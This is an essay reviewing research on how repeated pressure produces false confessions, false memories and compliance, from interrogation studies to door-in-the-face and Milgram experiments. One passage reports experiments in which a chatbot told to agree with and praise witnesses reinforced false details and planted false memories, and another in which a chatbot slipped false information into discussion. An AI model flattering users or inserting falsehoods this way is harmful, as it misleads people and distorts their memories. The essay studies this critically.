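*False Confessions*, a review by Welner, DeLisi and Janusewski published in *Behavioral Sciences & the Law* in late 2024, is the most detailed attack on this evidence. The Reid firm, which has an obvious interest in the subject, hosts a copy online. Welner is a forensic psychiatrist whose consulting firm, The Forensic Panel, promoted the review with a press release in which DeLisi accused some researchers of bias against the police. The other side has interests too, so the arguments should be judged on their merits. Drizin is a lawyer who has represented people convicted on disputed confessions, and Leo often testifies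 as an expert witness.

One criticism of the 2004 figures is that they mix time in custody with time under questioning. If police hold someone for six hours and then question them for one, the record might show a seven-hour interrogation. Welner and colleagues argue that waiting is nothing like being questioned. They cite a study of video recordings in which most young suspects who were left alone sat quietly, put their heads on the table or slept, but two cried and another sobbed loudly and hit his head against a wall.

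The criticism is fair, but Drizin and Leo had themselves warned in a footnote that lawyers sometimes report time in custody as time under interrogation. They added that some police departments deliberately leave suspects to "stew". Kassin and colleagues also state that the figures run from start to finish, whether or not the questioning was continuous. They think the waiting matters because isolation makes people more eager to escape and long detention often deprives them of sleep.

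If two-thirds of the time in every case was spent waiting, the median suspect still faced four hours of questioning, more than twice the usual length. Reid training advises investigators to stop after four hours in most cases, although Welner and colleagues insist that this is to avoid wasting time, not because of the risk of a false confession. Confusing waiting with questioning makes the figures much less precise, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

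Welner and colleagues also object to how Drizin and Leo chose their 125 cases, which they say include people who pleaded guilty without confessing to the police, people who made only damaging admissions, and people who insist that they never confessed. Gary Gauger's case illustrates the difficulty. In 1993 he found his father dead on the family's farm in Illinois, and the police later found his mother's body. Detectives falsely told him that he had failed a polygraph and that they had found bloody clothes in his bedroom. According to Kassin and colleagues, he concluded that he must have killed his parents during an alcoholic blackout. Gauger has said that he was only describing, at the detectives' request, how he might have done it. He was certainly innocent, since a member of a motorcycle gang was caught on tape boasting of the murders, but without a recording of the interrogation it is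 hard to say what kind of statement he made.

The more serious problem is the lack of a proper comparison group. Drizin and Leo acknowledged that their sample was not random, but argued that sampling ordinary interrogations to study false confessions would make as much sense as sampling healthy people to study lung cancer. But researchers established that smoking causes lung cancer partly by comparing patients with similar people who did not have it. The usual interrogation of an hour or two is a poor comparison for a murder case, in which police have more reason to persist whether or not the suspect is innocent. Better comparison groups would be murder suspects who confessed truthfully and innocent ones who never confessed.

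Welner and colleagues cite two studies that come closer to this. Hayley Cleary and Ray Bull surveyed 249 inmates in 2021 and found no link between the length of an interrogation and whether the suspect fully confessed. About a quarter of the inmates had intended to confess before the interrogation began, which would hide any effect of length on the rest. The other study, from 2011, asked offenders with mental illness about confessions they described as true or false. Interrogations of six hours or more were about equally common for true and false confessions.

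The second result is the best evidence against the claim that length causes false confessions, but it depends on offenders reporting their own innocence and correctly remembering how long they were interrogated. Welner and colleagues themselves dismiss other surveys of prisoners because nobody can check such claims. Welner also seems to have overlooked the study in a later chapter of *The Assessment of Disputed Confessions* (Welner, 2025), where he states that no study apart from Drizin and Leo's has examined interrogation length and false confessions.

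Prisoners' reports, if reliable, suggest that persistence is not the usual reason for a false confession. Welner and colleagues describe a survey of Scottish prisoners in which a third said they had falsely confessed to the police at least once. Of these, more than 62% said they did so mainly to cover for someone else, and only 4% said it was mainly to end their contact with the police. Most of the offences were not violent, however, so the survey provides little evidence about murder cases.

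### Who gives in

The same interrogation can affect two people very differently. The psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson designed a test of interrogative suggestibility, the tendency to accept what leading questions imply and to change answers after critical feedback. The tester reads out a story and asks questions about it, many of them misleading, then firmly tells the person that they have made mistakes and repeats the questions. The yield score counts how often the person accepts a misleading question, and the shift score counts how many answers change the second time.

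Shift measures fairly directly how someone responds to a persistent questioner, since the tester adds pressure but no new information. Kassin and colleagues report that shift is related to anxiety and low self-esteem, while yield is more closely related to memory and thinking. They also describe a 2021 meta-analysis, which found that in studies of real cases, people who had apparently confessed falsely scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher on suggestibility than others. In experiments, the difference was only 0.33. The true figure is uncertain because researchers often can't be sure which real confessions were false, and experiments can't apply anything like the pressure of a murder investigation.

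People with intellectual disabilities may not understand their rights or the consequences of an answer. At least 27 of Drizin and Leo's 125 suspects had such a disability, though Drizin and Leo stress that most known false confessors were of normal intelligence. Mental illness and past trauma also seem to increase the risk of a false confession, and a few people confess falsely under very little pressure. David MacKenzie, who had confessed to killing two elderly women, also confessed to a murder that had been invented to test him.

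It is unclear whether young suspects are more likely than older ones to confess falsely. Kassin and colleagues say that people under 21 are heavily overrepresented among false confessors compared with the general population. Welner and colleagues reply that the ages in the National Registry of Exonerations roughly follow the ages at which people commit crimes. Both can be true, because young people are also more likely to be suspects. To show that they are more likely to give in, researchers would have to compare them with older people who faced similar questioning.

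Innocence can also make suspects vulnerable, because innocent people often talk freely, assuming that the truth will protect them. Jeffrey Deskovic spent 16 years in prison for a rape and murder before DNA cleared him. He later said that he had been afraid, had told the police what they wanted to hear and had thought everything would be all right in the end.

Others lose confidence in their own memories. In Iceland in the 1970s, six people confessed to two supposed murders after long interrogations in solitary confinement. Five of them came to distrust their memories so deeply that they believed their confessions for between a month and several years. The case is some of the strongest evidence that prolonged pressure can change beliefs, but solitary confinement also kept the suspects away from anyone who might have told them they were wrong.

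### American prisoners in Korea

The Korean War provided a much larger test of whether captors could change people's beliefs, and researchers knew roughly how many people had been exposed. Chinese and North Korean forces captured about 7,000 Americans, more than a third of whom died in captivity. The Chinese tried to convert the survivors to communism through long lectures and compulsory group discussions. They also removed the men's leaders, recruited informers and withheld letters from home.

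The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed returning prisoners in 1953 and published his account of the programme in 1956. The men told him that the Chinese were extraordinarily patient and made the same demand again and again. Many prisoners thought this repetition was what eventually made the other techniques work. The demands also grew gradually, so a man who agreed to something trivial would soon face a slightly larger request.

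The Chinese indoctrination programme produced a good deal of compliance. Army researchers who studied the returned men later classified about 15% as serious collaborators and about 5% as active resisters. The other 80% had mostly tried to avoid trouble, though many had given in on small matters. Conversion was much rarer. Of more than 4,000 American survivors, only 21, or about 0.5%, refused to go home. Some of them had reason to fear punishment for informing on other prisoners, and most eventually left China. Schein concluded that the programme had changed few men's beliefs for the effort the Chinese had put into it.

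In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton described his interviews with 25 Westerners who had been held in Chinese prisons and 15 Chinese who had undergone "thought reform" outside them. Interrogators and cellmates had accused the Westerners for days and nights on end, often while the prisoners were chained and short of sleep. Nearly all of them confessed to something. A few still sounded like converts when they reached Hong Kong, but when Lifton followed up with his subjects some years later, most had moved away from what they had been taught.

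Lawrence Hinkle and Harold Wolff, two doctors who investigated Chinese interrogation methods for the US government, traced them to ordinary police practice in their 1956 report. They found no evidence of the science of brainwashing that many Americans at the time believed the Chinese had discovered. The captors, they found, relied on isolation, fatigue, lack of sleep, uncertainty and repeated questioning, with no sign that drugs or hypnosis played an important part.

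Returning prisoners had good reasons to hide any sympathy for communism in 1950s America, so the true number of converts may have been higher. Even so, months or years of pressure seem to have changed many people's behaviour but the lasting beliefs of only a few. Hunger, cold and fear, rather than persistence, surely caused some of the compliance. They do not as easily explain why there were so few lasting conversions, because they should have helped the persuaders.

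### Workshops that people could leave

Unlike prisoners, people at a religious workshop can usually leave. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied the Unification Church, known to outsiders as the Moonies, when newspapers and worried parents were accusing it of brainwashing recruits. The Church invited people to residential weekends, where friendly members gave them a lot of attention and lectured them on its theology. Those interested could go on to longer courses.

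In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), Barker followed more than 1,000 people who attended Unification Church workshops in the London area in 1979. About 90% did not join. Most of those who joined left of their own accord, and fewer than 4% of the original group were still members two years later. Barker concluded from these figures that the workshops could not be irresistible.

These people were already curious enough to spend a weekend with the Church, so the rate among the general public would presumably be even lower. But a 4% success rate is enough for a movement that can keep inviting new people.

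People who stayed for the longer courses were more likely to join, but they had chosen to stay and were probably the most sympathetic from the beginning. Barker's figures therefore suggest that a few days of intensive persuasion rarely produce a lasting commitment in people who can leave, but do not show what would have happened if the others had stayed.

### Duration as a cause

False confessions could tend to follow long interrogations even if nobody's resistance weakened over time. Suppose, for illustration, that a guilty suspect has a 40% chance of confessing in each hour of questioning, an innocent one has a 5% chance, and the police continue until they get a confession. On average, the guilty suspect would confess after two and a half hours and the innocent one after 20. A researcher who collected the confessions would find that the false ones had taken eight times as long, even though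 neither suspect's chance of confessing rose from one hour to the next.

Longer questioning would still produce more false confessions in this example, because a constant risk adds up over time, as it does with repeated requests. About 10% of innocent suspects would have confessed after two hours and 56% after 16. A time limit would therefore prevent many false confessions whether or not questioning wears people down.

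Welner and colleagues observe that in long interrogations that ended in false confessions, the police tended to become more forceful and unorthodox over time. The long questioning may have weakened the detective's restraint more than the suspect's resistance, so a suspect who confesses in the twelfth hour may be responding to a new threat or lie.

Researchers cannot separate these possibilities using collections of false confessions, because these leave out innocent people who held out until the police let them go. About 30 American states now require police to record some or all interrogations of suspects in custody. If researchers had access to enough complete video recordings, including those of suspects who were later cleared without ever confessing, they could count the hours of actual questioning, note when police introduced each lie or threat, and work out whether the chance of a false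 confession rises from one hour to the next.

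## Laboratory experiments on false confessions and false memories

In a laboratory, researchers know who is innocent because they arranged the offence. They can also randomly assign people to different kinds of pressure, and they see everyone who resists. But ethical experiments must be short and fairly harmless, and most have varied the questioner's tactics rather than how long the questioner persists.

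### The computer crash

Kassin and Kiechel (1996), in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, told students they were taking a reaction time test. Each student was warned that touching the ALT key would crash the computer, then typed what someone read aloud. The researchers had programmed the computer to crash after about a minute, and when it did, the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key. None of the students had pressed it, and all of them denied it at first. The experimenter then asked for a signed confession. If the student refused, the experimenter asked once more.

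Some students had typed slowly and others fast. For half of them, an assistant posing as a bystander claimed to have seen them hit the key. Afterwards, another assistant waiting outside the room asked what had happened. The researchers counted students as believing the accusation if they told this apparent stranger that they had caused the crash, and noted separately whether they invented details of how they did it. Horselenberg, Merckelbach and Josephs (2003), in *Individual differences and false confessions*, give the results for each group:

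| Group | Signed | Believed they had done it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow typing, no witness | 35% | 0% |
| Fast typing, no witness | 65% | 12% |
| Slow typing, false witness | 89% | 44% |
| Fast typing, false witness | 100% | 65% |
| All 75 students | 69% | 28% |

Overall, 9% invented details.

Everyone had first denied the charge, so even this brief procedure involved some persistence. Among students who typed slowly and faced no witness, a third signed when asked, but none came to believe they had done it. Some students believed it when they had typed fast enough to make a slip plausible, but belief became common only when someone claimed to have seen the slip. Internalisation therefore depended mostly on false evidence rather than on the request to sign.

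Signing cost these students nothing, which makes the result less surprising. Horselenberg and colleagues therefore ran a version with 34 women at Maastricht University and told them that signing would cut their pay for taking part from $10 to $2. The forbidden key was now SHIFT, and the experimenter herself claimed to have seen each woman press it. Twenty-seven signed, 14 told an apparent outsider that they were fully responsible, and 19 explained when, why and how they had hit the key.

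More women gave details than believed the accusation, partly because the researchers had asked what *could* have happened. Someone can answer that question without believing the accusation. Gary Gauger described his statement about his parents' deaths that way. The experiment had no group that could sign without a penalty, so it does not show how many signatures the $8 penalty prevented.

*Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) includes an experiment by Cole and colleagues in which the experimenter accused 55 students of breaking a lamp. Some of them also faced a false eyewitness. The experimenter tried up to three times to get a confession, but none of the students confessed. People can easily hit a key without noticing, but they usually know whether they have broken a lamp. The computer-crash results may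 therefore apply mainly to accusations that a person cannot rule out from memory.

Redlich and Goodman used the same method to compare young people with adults under identical questioning. They accused 12- and 13-year-olds, 15- and 16-year-olds and college students of crashing the computer. Catlin and colleagues report that the younger participants were more likely to sign a confession.

### Guilty and innocent people accused of cheating

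The computer-crash experiments tested only innocent people, so they could not show whether a tactic that produces false confessions also produces true ones. In *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*, Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005) created both guilty and innocent suspects. They paired each student with an assistant posing as another student, and told the pair to solve some logic problems together and others alone. In the guilty group, the assistant asked for help on a problem they were supposed to solve alone, and most students gave it. In the innocent group, she did not ask for help.

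The experimenter, who did not know which group the student was in, came back to the small, bare, windowless room. He said that the pair had given the same wrong answer, and that the professor in charge was upset, might treat it as cheating, and wanted a signed admission.

Some students also heard sympathy and excuses, such as that they surely hadn't realised what a big deal it was. Researchers call this minimisation. Others were offered a deal. If they signed, they would only have to come back for another session without credit, and if they refused, the experimenter would call in the professor, who would deal with the matter as he saw fit. A third group got both tactics and a fourth got neither. The analysis covered 296 students, half of them guilty:

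| Tactic | Guilty who confessed | Innocent who confessed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46% | 6% |
| Deal | 72% | 14% |
| Minimisation | 81% | 18% |
| Both | 87% | 43% |

Both tactics led to more confessions but made a confession weaker evidence of guilt. If half of all suspects are guilty, about 88% of those who confess are guilty when the questioner uses neither tactic, compared with 67% when the questioner uses both.

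If any student denied the accusation or hesitated, the experimenter went through the script again, up to three more times. The 6% figure is therefore a very rough measure of how often an accusation and up to four requests produce a false confession without minimisation or a deal. Each group had only about 37 students, so 6% means about two people. Adding both tactics, with the same limit on requests, produced about seven times as many false confessions. Russano and colleagues do not report at which request people signed, so the fourth could have worked better or worse than the first.

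They also asked students to rate how much pressure they had felt, from 0 to 10. Innocent students reported more pressure when the experimenter minimised the offence than when he did not (5.2 on average, against 3.5), although he was sympathetic. Guilty students felt about the same pressure either way.

### Repeating the question and repeating the evidence

Catlin and colleagues reviewed 29 such experiments, most of them with American college students. They divided the methods into accusatorial questioning, information-gathering questioning, which relies on rapport and open questions, and direct questioning. Accusatorial methods multiplied the odds of a false confession by about three compared with direct questioning, with a plausible range from 1.8 to 5. If 10% of innocent people confessed when asked directly, about 25% would confess under accusatorial methods. The reviewers warn that studies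 with less striking results may have gone unpublished.

The review also records how many attempts each experimenter made to get a confession, where this is known:

| Attempts to get a confession | Experiments |
|---|---|
| One | 7 |
| Two | 6 |
| Three | 11 |
| More than three | 1 |
| Unclear | 4 |

Only one experiment in the collection, the cheating study by Russano and colleagues, included more than three attempts. The collection therefore provides almost no evidence about what happens after the fourth request.

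In one of the 29 experiments, Paton and colleagues falsely accused 120 people of stealing a gift voucher. The interviewer was either friendly or stern, and used repetitive, leading or neutral questions, or minimisation. Repetitive questions produced fewer false confessions than neutral ones, and the friendly interviewer got more false confessions than the stern one. This is some of the most direct evidence on persistence in an interrogation, and it suggests that repetition annoys people rather than wearing them down. But the eight groups averaged only 15 people each, so another team would need to repeat the experiment before anyone relied on the result.

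Wright's dissertation, which Catlin and colleagues also summarise, looked at repeating false evidence instead of questions. In one of its studies, participants saw the false evidence immediately, after a delay, or immediately and then again, and repetition made it more effective. Together, the two experiments suggest that it matters what a persuader repeats. An innocent person who hears the same question again learns only that the questioner is dissatisfied, but someone who keeps seeing apparent proof may start to take it seriously. They might also conclude that nobody will ever believe them, and sign a confession for that reason.

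Gentle pressure also produced false confessions in other experiments. Klaver and colleagues accused 219 students of pressing a forbidden key. They told some not to worry because it was just an accident, and others that the whole project might now be delayed. The reassured students were more than four times as likely to confess falsely. Reassurance makes the consequences of signing a confession seem milder, and it probably provokes less defiance. This matters for AI because a chatbot that presses someone is more likely to sound kind than angry.

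### A night without sleep

Long interrogations often run through the night. *Sleep deprivation and false confessions* (Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2016) studied the effect of lost sleep alone. Over several sessions, 88 students at Michigan State University did computer tasks and read repeated warnings that pressing the Escape key could destroy valuable data. Half then slept in the laboratory for eight hours, while staff kept the other half awake all night.

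In the morning, each student saw a statement describing what they had done in the laboratory. It included the false claim that they had pressed Escape during their first visit, a week earlier. The researchers asked the students to type their names to confirm that it was accurate. Anyone who refused saw the statement again immediately, with more encouragement to sign.

This is one of the few confession experiments that report the result of each request separately. The middle column below, worked out from the published numbers, gives the success rate of the second request among those who had refused the first:

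| Group | Signed at first request | Signed at second, of those still refusing | Signed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slept | 8 of 44 (18%) | 9 of 36 (25%) | 17 of 44 (39%) |
| Stayed awake | 22 of 44 (50%) | 8 of 22 (36%) | 30 of 44 (68%) |

Half of the sleepless students signed at the first request, compared with 18% of the rested ones, so they were a little under three times as likely to sign. Frenda and colleagues reported this as 4.5 times the odds, which can be misread as 4.5 times the likelihood.

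The second request took only moments but raised the share of rested students who had signed by 20 percentage points, while a whole night without sleep had raised the share who signed at the first request by 32. The second request worked about as well as the first among rested students and somewhat less well among sleep-deprived students, perhaps because the most willing had already signed. With so few people, the difference between the two requests could be due to chance in both groups. The results fit a constant chance of giving in at each request at least as well as they fit resistance that weakens with repeated requests, but two requests are too few to tell these apart.

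Students who described themselves as very sleepy were much more likely to sign, whichever group they were in. Lack of sleep also had a bigger effect on people who had given quick, wrong answers to three short puzzles. In one puzzle, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten. Frenda and colleagues suggest that tired people are worse at foreseeing consequences and restraining impulses. They checked that nearly all the students could follow what they were reading, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation.

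It is less clear what the students believed, because a signature is evidence of compliance and nobody could be very sure about a single keystroke from a week before. The students also did not know what would happen if they signed. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a night awake can greatly increase false admissions, even without hours of questioning. When someone confesses at dawn after being questioned since the previous afternoon, lost sleep may therefore be a major cause.

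### Choosing relief now

*Temporal discounting* (2012) provides some of the evidence that people will admit to things for immediate relief. Madon, Guyll and colleagues interviewed 81 people about criminal and unethical things they might have done. Participants changed how often they admitted to these to avoid an immediate nuisance, even though this made a later one more likely. A second experiment with 143 people gave the same result.

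The laboratory's later work on tired suspects used the same basic arrangement, with 32 dull follow-up questions after each denial. Extra questions are a mild form of persistence, because the interviewer keeps going only if the person gives the unwelcome answer. Unlike suspects in a real interrogation, participants knew exactly what would follow each answer.

*How uncertain future consequences exacerbate a propensity among suspects to make short-sighted confession decisions* (Yang, 2012) reports interviews with 209 people that varied how certain and how distant a later consequence was. People made more short-sighted choices when the consequence was uncertain.

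These experiments cannot measure false confessions directly because the researchers did not know what their participants had done. A person who admits to more under pressure might be inventing misdeeds or disclosing real ones they had been hiding.

### Measuring who changes their answers

The Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale gives one score for accepting misleading questions (yield) and another for changing answers after criticism (shift). The version Horselenberg and colleagues used has 20 questions, 15 of them misleading, so yield runs from 0 to 15 and shift from 0 to 20.

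Horselenberg and colleagues had given the scale to their 34 participants about eight months before the keyboard experiment. On average, the women went along with 3.4 of the misleading questions and, after a single criticism, changed 5.8 of their 20 answers. They were psychology students with nothing at stake, and their scores were close to those in earlier student samples.

Shift counts any change of answer, including one from wrong to right. Some people would change an answer just because they had a second chance to think, and it is sensible to reconsider when someone who knows the story says you are wrong. The score also does not distinguish a person who now believes the new answer from one who is trying to satisfy the tester. It measures how readily someone changes answers under criticism, but not whether their judgement has failed.

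The scale also did not predict who would sign in the keyboard experiment. Women who signed, believed the accusation or invented details scored about the same as women who did not. So few refused to sign that only a very strong link would have shown up. Still, the result suggests that the situation can be enough to make most people give in, whatever their personality.

### False memories of committing a crime

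In *Constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime* (2015), Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter tried to persuade students that they had done something serious in early adolescence. They first asked the students' parents or other carers about real events from that period. An interviewer then questioned each student three times, about a week apart, on one real event and one invented one. For 30 of the students, the invented event was a crime, such as theft or assault, that involved contact with the police.

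When students said they could not remember, the interviewer encouraged them to keep trying. She told them that their parents had described the event, worked true details such as a friend's name into the story, and had them imagine how it might have happened. She suggested that most people can recover such memories if they try hard enough. By the third interview, Shaw and Porter classified 21 of the 30 students (70%) as having a false memory of the crime.

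Kimberley Wade, Maryanne Garry and Kathy Pezdek disputed this figure in *Deconstructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime* (2018). They argued that Shaw and Porter had counted people who only believed the event had happened, or were speculating about it, together with people who seemed to remember it. When they recoded the data with a stricter scheme that separated belief from memory, the rate of false memories fell to between 26% and 30%. Shaw defended the original coding in a reply, since researchers have no agreed test of when a description counts as a memory.

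The lower rate is more in line with other research. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis by Scoboria and colleagues that applied one coding scheme to eight earlier experiments with 423 people. About 30% formed a false memory of a childhood event, and another 23% accepted to some degree that it had happened. The rate of false memories rose to 46% when the suggestion included true personal details and an imagination exercise but no photograph of the event.

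The recoding has less bearing on whether persuasion can overcome judgement than it first appears to. A person who accepts that they committed an assault at 13, but has no memory of it, has still internalised a false accusation, as Michael Crowe seems to have done. The stricter coding lowers the estimate of how often suggestion produces vivid recollection, but does not establish how many students sincerely believed the story.

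It is also unclear how much the repetition contributed. All the students had three interviews, and the interviewer used the same mixture of false evidence, imagination and social pressure throughout. Another group, given the same techniques in one session and tested after the same delay, would have shown whether the two extra interviews made a difference. The students also had good reason to believe what they heard, because they thought it came from their parents.

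### Questioning by a chatbot

Chan and colleagues, most of them at the MIT Media Lab, extended this line of research to AI. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery at a shop, then randomly assigned them to four groups. One group got no questioning at this stage. Another answered 25 yes-or-no questions in an online survey, five of them misleading. A third answered the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script. The last group answered them from a generative chatbot, which used a language model to respond to each answer. The researchers introduced both chatbots as AI police interviewers.

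One misleading question asked whether there was a camera in front of the shop where the robbers dropped off the car, although they had arrived on foot. When someone said yes, the generative chatbot replied that this was correct, repeated the false detail, added that the camera had probably captured the vehicle and praised the witness's attention. All the participants then answered 25 further questions about the video, and answered them again a week later. The table shows the average share of the five false details that people accepted:

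| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The generative chatbot planted more false details than either the survey or the scripted chatbot, which did not differ reliably from each other. The extra false details therefore seem to have come mainly from the generative chatbot's replies rather than from the chat format. People questioned by the generative chatbot were also more confident in their false memories than people who were not questioned, both on the day and a week later.

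The 36.4% figure comes from an average of 1.82 false details out of five per person. It is not the share of people who formed false memories, although Chan and colleagues sometimes describe it as the share of users who were misled. The gap between the chatbot group and the unquestioned group shrank over the week from about 26 percentage points to 16, because errors in the unquestioned group nearly doubled. People in that group may have forgotten the video or picked up false details from the follow-up questions.

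The researchers had instructed this chatbot to agree with whatever the participant answered and reinforce it, so it did not press people who resisted. It should also have agreed with a witness who correctly said that there was no car. The experiment therefore tested flattery and elaboration on people who had already accepted a false suggestion. When the chatbot replied, these participants read more text, saw the false detail again, received praise and had an apparent authority confirm their answer. Any of these could explain the result.

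The experiment also does not show that AI is worse than a human interviewer, because it had no human interviewers. In an earlier experiment that Chan and colleagues cite, a social robot misled people about as much as a person did when each gave them wrong information before a memory test.

The study dates from 2024, and its chatbot followed a simple instruction that required little skill. The results show what agreeable feedback can do to memory in 10 to 20 minutes, but they are weak evidence about the abilities of the models now in use. *Slip Through the Chat*, a 2025 successor by several of the same researchers, had 180 people read an article, after which some read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. People misremembered more of the article when the summary contained false information, and a chatbot that slipped false information into the discussion misled them more than the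 summary did. This extends the finding from witness interviews to ordinary conversation about something one has read. As in the earlier study, the chatbot worked by inserting false details unobtrusively, not by arguing with people who rejected them.

### Low stakes and short sessions

Russano and colleagues expect that fewer people would confess in a real investigation than in their experiment, because the crimes and punishments are so much more serious. That is likely if all else is equal, since people sign more readily when little depends on it. But a detective investigating a murder can also apply more pressure, such as threatening a suspect with life in prison and keeping him in a room until morning. Low stakes weaken both the reasons to resist and the pressure to give in, so we cannot tell from the experiments alone whether their confession rates are higher or lower than those in real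 investigations.

The students took the situation seriously, however. Some weeks later, Russano and colleagues asked 83 of the participants to rate the stress of the interrogation on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.3, and 16% chose the highest rating. Two other participants had asked to leave during the interrogation. The experimenters let them go, as ethics required, and excluded them from the results, whereas a detective might have taken the request as a sign of guilt and continued.

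Conversations with chatbots are closer to the laboratory in this respect, because the user can usually leave and agreeing often has few immediate consequences. The more serious difference is duration. The experimenters who asked for confessions stopped after a handful of requests, and the witnesses in Chan and colleagues' experiment spent at most 20 minutes with the AI. Nobody in these studies kept refusing for an entire evening, or faced the same persuader the next day with a new approach. An experiment could allow up to 20 requests, pay people in full whenever they chose to leave, and ask them privately the next day what they believed. It would need enough participants that a useful number were still refusing at the end.

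## Studies of asking again after a refusal

Most people who ask twice want a favour, a donation or a signature, and the person they ask can walk away or hang up. Psychologists have studied such requests in experiments on streets, on campuses and by telephone. They record what people do but seldom measure whether anyone changed their mind.

### Asking why not

In 2009 the communication researcher Franklin Boster and colleagues tested a technique they called "dump-and-chase", a term from ice hockey. When someone refuses a request, the requester asks "Why not?" and tries to deal with the objection. PsyBlog's *Don't Take No For An Answer* describes two experiments that compared this with three established techniques, and reports that dealing well with objections can work better than those techniques.

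Asking why someone refused may give the requester an objection they can answer. Someone who says they are too busy may learn that the task takes two minutes. They must then agree, find another reason or be openly unhelpful. This is ordinary persuasion if the objection was sincere, but if it was a polite excuse, the answer removes the excuse without giving the person a better reason to help. Researchers could distinguish the two by having requesters answer some objections properly and others with empty words, such as "but I'd really like you to".

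Dump-and-chase combines a repeated request with a new argument. A small experiment by Robert Cialdini's team in 1975 came closer to testing repetition alone. They asked 24 people to chaperone a two-hour museum trip for a group of young people at risk of falling into crime. Whatever the answer, they then asked each person to chaperone the same group on a two-hour trip to the zoo. Eight people agreed to the museum trip, and seven of them also agreed to the zoo trip. Of the 16 who refused the museum trip, only one agreed to the zoo trip.

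The second request succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 33% for the first. With only 16 people, the true rate could be close to zero or as high as 30%, so it may be no lower than the 25% of rested students who signed a false statement at the second request in the sleep experiment. Still, a drop would be expected if most of the people willing to agree had already done so at the first request.

### Starting with a larger or smaller request

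Cialdini's team found that people were much more likely to agree to a request after refusing a larger one. In the door-in-the-face technique, the requester starts with something so demanding that nearly everyone refuses, then asks for what they wanted all along. The team first asked people to become long-term mentors to young offenders. After refusing, 50% agreed to a single trip to the zoo, compared with 17% of people who were asked only about the trip. When the requester described both options and let people choose, 25% agreed to the trip, so the contrast between the two requests does not explain most of the effect. FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, records a successful replication in 2021 with similarly high rates of agreement.

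Foot-in-the-door reverses the order, with the requester asking for a small favour first and a larger one afterwards. It is not strictly persistence, because the target agreed to the first request. It resembles the gradually growing demands that American prisoners in Korea described.

Reviews that pool many experiments find smaller effects than the zoo study did. They usually report a correlation, r, which is 0 if the technique makes no difference and 1 if it completely determines who agrees. If the groups are the same size and half of all participants agree, an r of 0.14 means about 57% agree when the technique is used and 43% when it isn't.

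| Year of review | Technique | Verbal agreement | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Foot-in-the-door | 0.17 (agreement and action together) | |
| 1984 | Door-in-the-face | 0.15 (agreement and action together) | |
| 2012 | Door-in-the-face | 0.126 | 0.052, not significant |
| 2025 | Door-in-the-face | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The first of these reviews, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* by Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), found that both techniques worked only for causes that benefit others. The second, by Thomas Feeley and two colleagues, found that door-in-the-face made people more likely to say yes, but not reliably more likely to follow through. Feeley told the University at Buffalo (2012) that thousands of communication specialists had used the technique assuming it always worked. The *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) covers more experiments and found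 that the technique had a statistically significant but still small effect on follow-through.

Saying yes ends an awkward conversation immediately, but people have to turn up at the zoo later, when the requester is gone. The reviews give this explanation some support. In 2012 Feeley's team found that the technique raised verbal agreement more for volunteering than for donations, while the 2025 review found that it raised action more for donations. People can often donate on the spot, before they have had time to reconsider.

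The effect also depends on how soon the second request follows the refusal. In another experiment from 1975, Arnie Cann and colleagues telephoned people and asked them to spend two hours counting cars for a road safety campaign. Nearly all refused. When the caller immediately asked them to hand out 15 leaflets instead, almost 90% agreed, compared with 62% of people who heard only the request about leaflets. When the caller waited 7 to 10 days before asking about the leaflets, half agreed.

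The door-in-the-face effect seems to depend on what the target feels towards the particular requester. It disappears when a different person makes the second request, whereas someone tired by refusing should find it harder to refuse anyone. People who had a week to recover refused more often, which fits the idea that resistance runs out, but refusing one request by telephone hardly tires anyone.

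Cialdini thought that people agree to the second request out of obligation, because the requester has made a concession and politeness calls for one in return. Daniel O'Keefe and Marianne Figge proposed guilt instead. Guilt fades, which would explain why the delay matters. Larger concessions do not work better, which is a problem for Cialdini's account. Lohyd Terrier and Robert Joule found that the technique was less effective when the requester said they understood that the person might not be able to accept. Acknowledging resistance helped in the tuition experiments, but the dean did so before asking, whereas a requester who excuses a refusal also relieves the guilt that might have led the person to agree.

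Refusing one request can also make people more likely to refuse the next. Magdalena Paska asked drivers in a supermarket car park to sign a petition for removing the parking spaces reserved for disabled people, and 37.5% agreed. She first asked other drivers to help collect signatures. They all refused, and only 12.5% of them then signed. In a second experiment, a third of students signed a petition against public support for homeless people when asked only that, but none did after refusing to join a protest. The larger request may have made people notice what they were being asked to support. If so, asking again is least useful when the person has a moral objection, but the evidence is two experiments by one researcher.

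Some people may react badly even to harmless requests. UT Austin News' *Popular 'Door-in-the-Face' Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013) describes research in which the technique could backfire with people who think less concretely. As with the political advertisements, a small average effect could hide opposite reactions among different people.

### Milgram's four prods

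The best-known experiments on obedience also tested repeated requests. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale to give another person stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake, and the person receiving them was an actor. In the most famous version, about two-thirds of volunteers went all the way to 450 volts. When a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter used up to four standard prods in a fixed order.

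Jerry Burger partly repeated the experiment in 2009. Haslam, Reicher and Birney, in *Nothing by mere authority*, list the prods and report how many of Burger's participants continued after each one:

| Prod | Continued after it |
|---|---|
| "Please continue" or "Please go on" | 64% |
| "The experiment requires that you continue" | 46% |
| "It is absolutely essential that you continue" | 10% |
| "You have no other choice, you must go on" | 0% |

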